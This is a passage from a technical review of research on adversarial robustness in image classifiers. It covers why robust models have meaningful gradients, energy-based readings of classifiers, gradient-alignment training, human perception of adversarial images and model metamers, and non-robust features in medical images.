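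The next table compares the two gradients with one that points exactly along the line between the class means.

| Gradient | Angle from the line between the means | Accuracy on clean data | Distance from a class mean to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, (1, 30) | 71° | 99.9% | 0.33 |
| Robust, (0.84, 2.19) | 52° | 95.8% | 0.64 |
| Along the means, (1, 0.3) | 0° | 86.2% | 1.04 |

The third theorem generalises the change in angle. The standard gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and the robust one along $\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu$. If $\angle(a, b)$ is the angle between two vectors, then

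$$\max_\mu \angle\left(\mu,\, \Sigma_r^{-1}\mu\right) < \max_\mu \angle\left(\mu,\, \Sigma^{-1}\mu\right).$$

Each side is the largest angle that any class means could produce. Its cosine is $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest learned variance to the smallest. In the example, $\kappa$ falls from 100 to 8.7, and the largest angle falls from 79° to 53°. Because the theorem covers only this worst case, it doesn't guarantee a smaller angle for any particular pair of means. In two dimensions, however, the formulas give a smaller angle for every pair, except when the means lie along an axis and the angle is already zero.

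In this model, the standard classifier's gradient is misaligned because the classifier uses a non-robust feature that improves its accuracy, and robust training aligns the gradient by giving up some of that accuracy. But the model covers only part of what researchers see in photographs. A linear classifier's gradient has the same direction for every input, so the theorems don't explain how a robust network's gradient can trace the outline of a particular dog. The model also treats the direction between the class means as the meaningful one, but for photographs that direction is the difference between two blurry average images.

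### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues begin with the best possible classifier, one that knows exactly how common every image is in every class. If the classes are equally frequent, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\log p(y=i\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i) - \sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=j).$$

Each term on the right is a direction in which images of some class become more common. If photographs lie on a thin data manifold, these directions run along it, and so does their combination. Anything unrelated to the label cancels, because it contributes the same vector to every term and the class probabilities in the sum add up to 1. A lawn cancels, for example, if lawns are equally common behind cats and dogs. The best classifier's gradient is therefore confined to the parts of the picture that distinguish the classes, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal.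 They propose that a gradient looks meaningful to people exactly when it lies along this "signal manifold".

To connect this with robustness, they split a small random perturbation $u$ into a part along the manifold and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. A model is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u)-f(x)\right)^2} \le \rho.$$

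For very small perturbations, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is the gradient times $u$, so this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. Off-manifold robustness is therefore the same property as having gradients along the manifold. Why robust training should produce this property is an open question, since the training methods penalise sensitivity equally in every direction.

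This happens because only some of that sensitivity is useful. A penalty on the squared gradient splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. A network can't tell classes apart without on-manifold sensitivity, so reducing it raises the loss on the training images. Off-manifold sensitivity can shrink without raising that loss. This is exactly true of linear models. If all the training data lie on a plane, the part of the weights perpendicular to the plane never affects the loss. Standard gradient descent therefore leaves that part at its random starting value, while any penalty on the size of the weights shrinks it to zero.

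Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it, and used it to estimate the 128 directions along the manifold at each image. They then compared how much a classifier's output changed under random perturbations along and off the manifold.

Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the training, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity hardly changed. Past a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply with it. They call these three regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. Gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training all produced this pattern. With each method, the gradients were most similar to a diffusion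 model's estimates in the middle regime, as the account predicts. The diffusion estimates depend on a noise level, which the researchers set by eye before the comparison (0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for small ImageNet images).

They also placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the irrelevant letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

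But the sensitivity curves are weaker evidence than they look, because when off-manifold sensitivity first falls below on-manifold sensitivity, most of the gradient still points off the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the manifold is estimated to have only 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 directions off it. A gradient spread evenly over all directions would respond equally to on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length, but only 4% of its squared length would lie along the manifold. For that share to reach half, the average squared response to on-manifold perturbations would have to be 23 times the average for off-manifold perturbations of the same length.

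*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, a 2026 paper on explaining a model's decisions, uses the off-manifold account to justify its choice of robust networks. The equivalence theorem is proved, but the evidence that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness is experimental, and Srinivas and colleagues list the lack of a theory for this step as a limitation.

### Is the best classifier aligned?

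The two explanations contradict each other on whether the best classifier has aligned gradients. In the two-Gaussian model, standard training finds the best classifier for clean data, but that classifier's gradient is misaligned by 71°, and robust training moves away from that classifier. In the off-manifold account, the best classifier has aligned gradients, and moderate robust training moves towards it.

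The contradiction comes from assuming a single thin manifold. Suppose instead that cats lie on one sheet and dogs on a parallel sheet very close to it. The best classifier's gradient would then point across the gap, and a tiny step in that direction would change the predicted class. A predictive pattern with very low variance, such as the second coordinate in the example, creates this kind of gap.

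An autoencoder could easily miss a faint feature that predicts the class. In the two-Gaussian example, the best linear autoencoder limited to one number would keep a direction about 9° from the first axis. If that direction is treated as the manifold, 97% of the standard gradient's squared length lies off it, compared with 75% for the robust gradient. By this measure, robust training would make the model more off-manifold robust, even though the model gave up a feature that was right 99.9% of the time. An autoencoder that compresses a photograph into 128 numbers also has to discard faint detail, whether or not that detail predicts the class.

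Earlier experiments suggest that both kinds of sensitivity contribute. Training on $D_{\text{det}}$ succeeds, so the static contains some class information. Nakkiran's ensemble attack produces perturbations that fool one network, but a new network learns nothing from them, as we would expect if they came from leftover off-manifold sensitivity.

### Reading a classifier as a density over images

Another explanation starts from the observation that a classifier's scores can also describe how probable images are. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, set this out. A network gives image $x$ a score $f_y(x)$ for each class $y$, and the usual softmax formula turns the scores into class probabilities:

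$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}.$$

One can also treat each numerator as an unnormalised probability of the image and the class together:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is an unknown constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels $Z$ and gives back the softmax, so the classifier is unchanged. Energy-based models assign low energy to probable images. Here, the energy of an image with its class is $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$, and the energy of the image alone is $E(x) = -\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$.

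On this reading, the gradient of the "cat" score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a cat picture. The gradient would have to look meaningful if the implied density were accurate, but standard training does not reward an accurate density, because the classification loss depends only on the differences between scores. For example, a network that gives one image scores of 2 and 0 and another image scores of 12 and 10 assigns both the same class probabilities (88% and 12%), but its implied density is about 22,000 times as high for the second image.

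Grathwohl and colleagues trained the density explicitly by adding a second objective to the classification loss. They generated images by taking noisy gradient steps towards higher density, then updated the weights to make real images more probable and the generated ones less so. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 92.9% accuracy. Its Inception Score was 8.76, compared with 7.5 for the robust classifier of Santurkar and colleagues.

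Adversarial training resembles this procedure because both methods search for images by following input gradients, then change the weights to counteract what the search found. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, wrote the classification loss in terms of energy to compare them:

$$L(x,y) = E(x,y) - E(x).$$

The two searches go in opposite directions. Energy-based training starts from noise, searches for an image with low energy and then raises that image's energy. In adversarial training, the attack starts from a photograph and searches for a nearby image with high energy, and the weight update then lowers that image's energy. Zhu and colleagues argue that both methods leave the energy low and smooth around real photographs. When they tracked adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data,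 attacks consistently raised $E(x,y)$ and weight updates consistently lowered it, but the updates had no consistent effect on $E(x)$.

Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped $E(x)$ when generating pictures from an existing robust classifier, and the pictures improved. They then trained a network with attacks that raised only $E(x,y)$ and a loss that included the density of the images, which lifted the Inception Score from 7.50 to 8.80. They also trained ordinary classifiers on images with random noise, reasoning that noise raises energy too, though less efficiently than an attack. With noise of size 24/255, the classifiers produced recognisable cars, birds and ships, but with 8/255 the shapes were hard to make out.

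Adversarial training resembles energy-based training only in part. *Your Classifier Can Do More* describes adversarial examples as points of low density. Energy-based training should assign such points high energy, but adversarial training lowers their energy. Low, smooth energy near photographs also doesn't explain why gradients are useful far from them, where image generation begins.

For their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten class scores and compared the sum with a diffusion model that does not use class labels. Neither standard nor adversarial training directly constrains that sum, so the similarity they found must depend partly on something else, such as the kinds of function that networks tend to learn.

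If fitting a density and resisting attacks are related, energy-based training should give some robustness by itself. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that an energy-based model trained without attacks kept more accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at L-infinity budgets above about 13/255. But the energy-based model was only 49.6% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. It also moved each attacked image through ten random sampling steps per class before classifying it, and tests with weak attacks can easily overstate the robustness of this kind of defence.

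### Training for aligned gradients without attacks

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this by training networks to have particular input gradients, without showing them any attacked images. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\right)\right),$$

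where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $C$ is the number of classes, $g(x,t)$ is a target gradient for class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The cosine compares only directions, so the loss doesn't directly penalise large gradients.

Nobody knows the correct target gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simple ones point from the image $x$ towards a representative of the class, $g(x,t) = r_t - x$. The representative $r_t$ was an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image most similar to $x$ in a sample from the class. Other targets come from a diffusion model that can work with or without a class label. By Bayes' rule, the difference between its estimates with and without the label gives $\nabla\log p(t\mid x_\tau)$, where $x_\tau$ is the image with a moderate amount of noise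 added.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

| Network | Training | Unmodified images | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | One-image targets | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18 | Class-average targets | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18 | Diffusion targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
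| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Transformer | Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Transformer | One-image targets | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Transformer | Class-average targets | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Transformer | Diffusion targets | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Transformer | Adversarial, L2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
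| Transformer | Adversarial, L-infinity | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

The robustness appears to be real, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. On the ResNet, diffusion targets nearly matched the robustness of L2 adversarial training, but accuracy on clean images was eight points lower. They were clearly more robust than L2 adversarial training on the transformer. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, their robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 was 65.96%, compared with 46.04% for L2 adversarial training. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust.

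The method also helped when added to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. It raised robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% against L-infinity attacks and from 57.41% to 62.66% against L2 attacks, which the training had not included.

A toy experiment with two-dimensional data shows the reason for the robustness. The points lie on a line, in clusters that alternate between two classes. An attacker may move a point by 15, but the midpoint between neighbouring clusters is about 22 away, so a classifier could resist every attack. A standard network separated the clusters perfectly, but its boundary ran so close to the line that its accuracy under attack was 0%. A network trained with targets that pointed along the line reached 75.5%. The standard network was vulnerable only to moves off the line, which is the data manifold here, as in the account of Srinivas and colleagues.

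### Do the targets bring their own robustness?

Ganz and colleagues avoided targets taken from robust classifiers because those would have made the argument circular. But the diffusion targets may still introduce robustness through noise. The gradient of $\log p(t\mid x_\tau)$ is the gradient of the best classifier for noisy images, and that classifier can't use patterns that the noise hides.

This effect is strong in the two-Gaussian example. Adding noise of variance 0.1 to both coordinates changes the best classifier's gradient from $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ to $(\Sigma + 0.1I)^{-1}\mu$, which is about $(0.91, 2.73)$. Its angle from the line between the means falls from 71° to 55°, close to the 52° that robust training gave, although no attack was used. Training a network to copy gradients like these is similar to training it on noisy images, which was already known to make networks robust.

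Ganz and colleagues found that targets taken at very low noise levels look meaningless. They attribute this to the diffusion model's two estimates being almost identical at those levels. Another possible reason is that the correct gradient contains non-robust features when there is little noise, as in the example, where the gradient is $(1, 30)$.

The simpler targets contain no noise, but they favour robustness in a different way. The score $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_t\|^2$ has gradient $r_t - x$, so a network that matched the one-image targets perfectly, in both length and direction, could simply be picking the class whose chosen image is nearest to $x$. This classifier would be crude, but faint patterns would hardly affect it. The loss falls as the network moves towards this classifier, and any sensitivity to faint patterns counts as misalignment.

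The one-image results also suggest that the targets don't have to make much sense to people. An arrow from a photograph of a frog to one arbitrary photograph of a ship looks like an overlay of the two. Training with such targets still gave the ResNet 46.63% robust accuracy under the L2 budget, almost the same as training with the class averages. A sharper test would use targets that vary just as smoothly from image to image but have no visible connection to the class, such as arrows towards a fixed random pattern for each class. If these worked as well, the robustness would come from the smoothness of the targets rather than their meaning to people.

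### Aligned gradients without robustness

A classifier's gradients can look meaningful even if it isn't robust. Adding the same function to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged, an observation that *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* credits to a 2021 paper by Srinivas and Fleuret. Suppose we add a good generative model's log-density for the image, multiplied by a large number, to all ten scores of a fragile standard classifier. The gradient of every score then points towards more natural images and looks meaningful. But every adversarial example still works, because the class probabilities are the same as before.

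This construction gives the same picture for every class, so it fails a stricter test in which following the "ship" gradient must produce a ship. The same trick partly works on the simple targets. In the one-image version, $r_t$ and $x$ are unrelated photographs, so about half of each target's squared length comes from $-x$, which is the same for all classes. A network can match that half by adding the same function to every class score, which does not make it more robust.

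The transformer comes closer to a real counterexample. Ganz and colleagues judged its gradients to be more aligned after training with the simple targets than after standard training, yet its accuracy under the L-infinity attack was at most 0.21%. Its accuracy under the L2 attack was about 14% or 15%, so alignment had helped a little.

A small misaligned part of the gradient is enough to explain this difference. Suppose a gradient consists of a visible pattern of length 1, spread evenly over 300 pixel values, and static of length 0.3, spread evenly over all 3,072. Its cosine similarity to the visible pattern is 0.96, so the pattern would dominate a picture of the gradient. The static adds little to the effect of an L2 attack, because it raises the length of the gradient by only 4%. But the effect of an L-infinity attack depends on the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum is about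 17 for the visible pattern, and the static adds another 15 from the remaining values, which nearly doubles the damage the attack can do.

Alignment also says nothing about how close the decision boundary is. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the formula for a locally linear classifier, whose boundary lies at a distance of

$$\frac{|W^\top x + \alpha|}{\|W\|}$$

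from $x$, where $W$ is the difference between the gradients of two class scores and $\alpha$ is the difference between their constant terms. If $|\alpha|/\|W\|$ is at most $\lambda$, the distance is at most $\|x\| + \lambda$. This is an upper bound, so by itself it guarantees no robustness. If $W$ also points along $x$, the distance is at least $\|x\| - \lambda$, which does give a guarantee when $\lambda$ is small. Without a limit on the constant terms, the boundary could pass right next to $x$ even with perfect alignment. The formula also holds only as long as the network stays linear between $x$ and the boundary.

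Robustness doesn't guarantee alignment either, as the excessively robust networks of Srinivas and colleagues show.

### What alignment implies about non-robust features

An aligned gradient is reasonable evidence that a network has become less sensitive to most faint patterns, at least in the L2 norm. It can't show that the network ignores them all, because static too weak to see in the gradient can still matter to an L-infinity attack. It also doesn't show whether the photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, because robust training would produce a clearer gradient whether it suppressed useful non-robust features, as in the two-Gaussian model, or removed sensitivity that was never useful.

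The accuracy lost in adversarial training is consistent with both possibilities. Under the first, giving up useful features should reduce accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues would also expect a loss whenever training goes far enough to reduce sensitivity along the manifold.

A version of the relabelling experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train autoencoders of increasing size and keep the smallest one whose reconstructions a standard network classifies as accurately as the original photographs, since it must preserve nearly everything that network uses. They would attack the network towards random classes, remove the part of each perturbation along the autoencoder's manifold, and train a new network on photographs altered only by the remainder. If the off-manifold account is a complete explanation, the new network should do no better than chance on unaltered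 photographs. If it did much better, directions off the autoencoder's manifold would contain information about the class, and robust training would be making gradients clearer partly by discarding that information.

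## Whether people can perceive what the models use

Researchers studying adversarial examples have claimed that people can't see non-robust features and that people find a robust model's gradients meaningful. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested related claims in controlled experiments.

Calling a perturbation "imperceptible" can mean any of three things:

- **Noticing:** people can't tell that the image has changed.
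- **Use:** people can't use the change to classify the image, even when they have to guess.
- **Evidence:** people wouldn't count the change as a reason to think the image shows the attacker's class.

All three claims hold for the panda image that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon, since a screen may not show the change. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that such cases may reflect the limits of eyes and displays rather than the way people recognise objects. With larger changes, some of the three claims can be true while others are false.

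### Attacked photographs shown for a moment

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked 38 people to sort photographs into two classes, such as cat and dog. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns. At this speed people make some mistakes even on unaltered images, so a small effect from altering them can be measured. The brain also has little time for feedback between its visual areas, and the networks in the experiment had no such feedback.

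Elsayed and colleagues designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, through an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They limited each perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 32/255, four times the common 8/255. They chose this limit so that people could notice the perturbation but, given time, would still name the picture the same way, so the experiment doesn't test whether people notice perturbations. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upright perturbations fooled two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time, while the inverted ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

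People made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, analysed the same data and put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points, with a Cohen's d of 0.66. (Cohen's d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores.)

Extra mistakes could simply mean that the attack had spoiled the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they perturbed a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so they could use the perturbation to some extent.

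The attacks generally didn't change people's answers when people had unlimited time. In a later untimed test with 50 people, Veerabadran and colleagues found an error rate of 13.5% on attacked images of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% on the control images. They accept that the perturbations may have hidden details people needed, which could also explain part of the effect at short exposures.

### Smaller changes and unlimited time

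Veerabadran and colleagues then used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they wanted. In each trial, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose which looked more like a member of a given class. Both versions had the same obvious content, so people couldn't use it to choose between them.

| The two versions | Participants | Choices that matched the networks (95% interval) |
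|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object attacked towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object attacked towards "cat", and the same object attacked towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

The classes varied, and the table gives examples. People might have chosen the sharper picture in the first experiment and the more distorted one in the second. In a separate control, people did find the attacked versions more distorted than the mirrored ones, so they can notice at least some of these perturbations. Distortion can't explain the third experiment, because people answered differently about the same pair of images depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. But the questions were strange, such as which of two photographs of an omelette looked more like a cat.

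Even at the smallest budget, people in the third experiment made choices consistent with the attack on 52% of trials. The effect is small (Cohen's d is 0.18) but very unlikely to be chance. So the claim about use is false if it means that people get nothing from such perturbations. The claim about evidence has more support, because people made few errors, even at 16/255, when they saw a single attacked image and had to say what it was.

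### Why a small effect is not a shared feature

On the same trials, people agreed with the attacks 52% of the time, and a neural network that was not used to make the attacks agreed with them 85.3% of the time. If an observer detects the relevant difference on some trials and guesses on the rest, these rates imply that people detected it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

The effect in people doesn't require non-robust features either, because an attack also pushes ordinary, visible features slightly towards the target class. Goh measured this leakage in the relabelled datasets. If a person judges which of two images looks furrier, and the judgement has some random error, a real difference of only about a twentieth of the typical error is enough for them to be right 52% of the time.

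Veerabadran and colleagues also made their attacks in a way that favours leakage. Each attack had to fool six networks at once and keep working when the image was rotated, shifted or resized. Requirements like these remove the quirks of single networks and favour larger structures, which people are more likely to see.

A fifth experiment supports the same conclusion. In it, 396 people saw two attacks on the same photograph, one computed from convolutional networks and one from networks that use self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image interact directly. People clearly preferred the self-attention version as an example of the target class (Cohen's d was 0.91). Its perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. People may therefore be influenced by a faint outline in the attack, which a robust feature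 could also detect.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. That may be right, but their experiments can't rule out that robust features leaked into the perturbations and swayed people's choices. A better test would use perturbations that change the answers of standard networks but barely change the last-hidden-layer activations of several robust networks. If people still chose the attack's target class more than half the time, they would probably share some non-robust features with standard networks.

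### Guessing what a network answered

Zhou and Firestone instead tested whether people can work out what wrong label a network gave an image. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. Most of the experiments used "fooling" images, patterns that look like no particular object but that a network labels confidently. In most of the experiments, people had to guess the network's label.

In the first experiment, people picked the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure exaggerates the agreement between people and the network. In a task with 48 images and 48 possible labels, anyone who matched the network on two or more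 images counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it on one. By this count, 45% of people guessing at random would agree with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of that task matched the network on as many as half the images.

Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

| Images | Options | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
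| Fooling patterns, network's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, network's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with some pixels altered | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

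Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. One of the fooling patterns is an orange curve that a network labels "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. People may pick "volcano" over "bagel" just because of the colour, so the researchers offered other labels that suited an orange curve equally well, such as "table lamp" and "missile". With four options per image, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A second group of 100 people, given random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. With new static-like images made to fool two networks, agreement was at chance overall, and no single image was significantly above chance.

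These experiments are only indirect evidence about non-robust features, because most of the images were not made by changing a photograph within a small limit. The altered digits are the closest to that kind of image, and people's agreement with the model was low for them even though the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the panda picture, even when choosing between just those two labels.

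Their results are more useful for showing that people can use a feature to choose a label without treating it as evidence of what the picture shows. As Zhou and Firestone put it, a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. When a network has to label every image, or a person has to choose from a fixed set of labels, the labels don't show this difference. Someone who picks "volcano" because of an orange curve doesn't believe that the picture shows a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues think networks often rely on features that people "can see but ignore". If so, better eyesight wouldn't make people agree with the networks, because people already see these features but don't treat them as evidence.

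### Changes computed from robust models

If robust models use features that people also use, attacks computed from those models should change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 people recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed. The attacks came from a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, with L2 budgets of up to 30 for the main comparisons.

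At a budget of 30, attacks from a network trained with a budget of 3 made people choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Attacks from the standard network did not make people more likely to choose the target class. The effect was nearly the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on the very brief glimpses that Elsayed and colleagues used.

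The changes, which have an L2 length of up to 30, are small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs of this size. Random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people recognising the object, and blending in a real photograph of the target class up to the same distance didn't make people report that class. But a budget of 30 is ten times the one used in training, and spread evenly it would change every pixel value by about 20/255. Gaziv and colleagues did not ask whether people noticed a change. Their experiment shows that people readily treat what a robust network adds to a picture as a sign of the target class.

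A comparison with Veerabadran and colleagues shows that changes of similar L2 length seldom alter what people call a picture when they come from standard networks, but usually do when they come from a robust one. For the images in that study, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 28. The two studies used different tasks and viewing times, but Gaziv and colleagues found the same contrast within a single experiment.

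The people may not have been mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the clean photograph's label, because they assumed the attack was too small to change the true class. That assumption is doubtful when most people give the altered image a different label.

People also differed from the robust networks, typically needing about twice as large a change as a second robust network did before they made as many errors. Increasing the training budget didn't steadily close this gap. Attacks from the network trained with a budget of 3 affected people more than those from networks trained with budgets of 1 or 10. Srinivas and colleagues likewise found the best alignment at an intermediate level of robustness.

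### Model metamers

Attacks reveal where a network is too sensitive, because its answer changes when a person's would not. A network can also be too insensitive, treating two images as equivalent when they look completely different to people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested for this. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same values as a natural image at some stage of a network. To make one, the researchers started from random noise and used gradient descent to match the values, as in the construction of the robust dataset. They accepted the result only if the network also gave both images the same class.

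Every classifier has many metamers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048, so a huge range of images must produce the same values in that layer. If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise its metamers. To test this, Feather and colleagues showed metamers to groups of about 20 people, who sorted each image into one of 16 categories.

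People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks but were near chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were no easier to recognise. The pattern was the same for sounds made in this way from two speech-recognition networks.

Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random noise of the same size did not. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' earlier finding that matching a robust network's representation recovers a picture resembling the target. But people still recognised every robust network's late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs. The scores probably understate this gap, because people choosing from only 16 options can label even a badly distorted image correctly.

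A network can be robust and still have unrecognisable metamers. For example, a classifier can tell Nakkiran's white squares from his black ones just by averaging all the pixel values. It resists large perturbations, but it gives the same output for a photograph of a face and a uniform grey square with the same average. Adversarial training doesn't directly penalise a network for ignoring large changes that should matter.

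Greater robustness may therefore not bring a network closer to human perception. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the final-stage metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Two modified versions of AlexNet provide stronger evidence. One smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers far more often.

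Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers of a standard network, and the ones they did recognise tended to come from the same models and stages as those that people recognised. So much of what a standard network ignores is specific to that network. Nakkiran's adversarial bugs are the opposite fault, in which a single network responds to something it should ignore. Adversarial training reduces both faults, since the metamers of robust networks were also easier for other networks to recognise.

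The metamer test can rule a model out, but passing it proves little. A program that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself. Gradient descent may also find some kinds of metamer more easily than others, which could distort comparisons between networks.

People might also have individual blind spots. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because nobody can compute a person's metamers by gradient descent through the brain. *MAME* presents a method that explores metamers using feedback from human observers instead. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable in a system that recognises objects, since changing a network's training or design can remove many of its blind spots.

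## Whether input attacks reveal a flaw in what training learned

A successful attack shows that a network responds to some small pattern in an image, but not that it relies on such patterns to classify ordinary images. If the network doesn't rely on them, the attack has found a weakness that never affects how it classifies those images. Two studies from 2026 looked for such reliance, one in medical images and one in unaltered photographs.

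### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasounds. They used a convolutional network, random target classes as in $D_{\text{rand}}$ and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and attacked only the training images that the network classified correctly.

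Because some classes are much larger than others, the results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. The network trained on the attacked images reached 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

With random labels, the attack can leak ordinary visible features into the images, so the tissue result may overstate how much the fine patterns contribute. Leakage is a harder explanation to apply to the X-ray result, because the X-rays have only two classes, pneumonia and normal. If the target always differed from the true class, every image was labelled with the other class, a fixed rule as in $D_{\text{det}}$, and a network that learned from the visible content would have scored below 50%.

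Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially and tested them on images that had been blurred, compressed, made noisy or changed in contrast. The table gives two of the five sets.

| Images | Training | Clean test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
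| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 points across the five datasets. It raised accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except the chest X-rays.

The corruption test favours the robust networks to some extent. Blur, noise and compression damage fine detail, which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. The standard networks were also not trained on corrupted images, and Mouton and colleagues accept that such training might shrink the gap. They used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Scans from other hospitals would be a more realistic test, but they had none.

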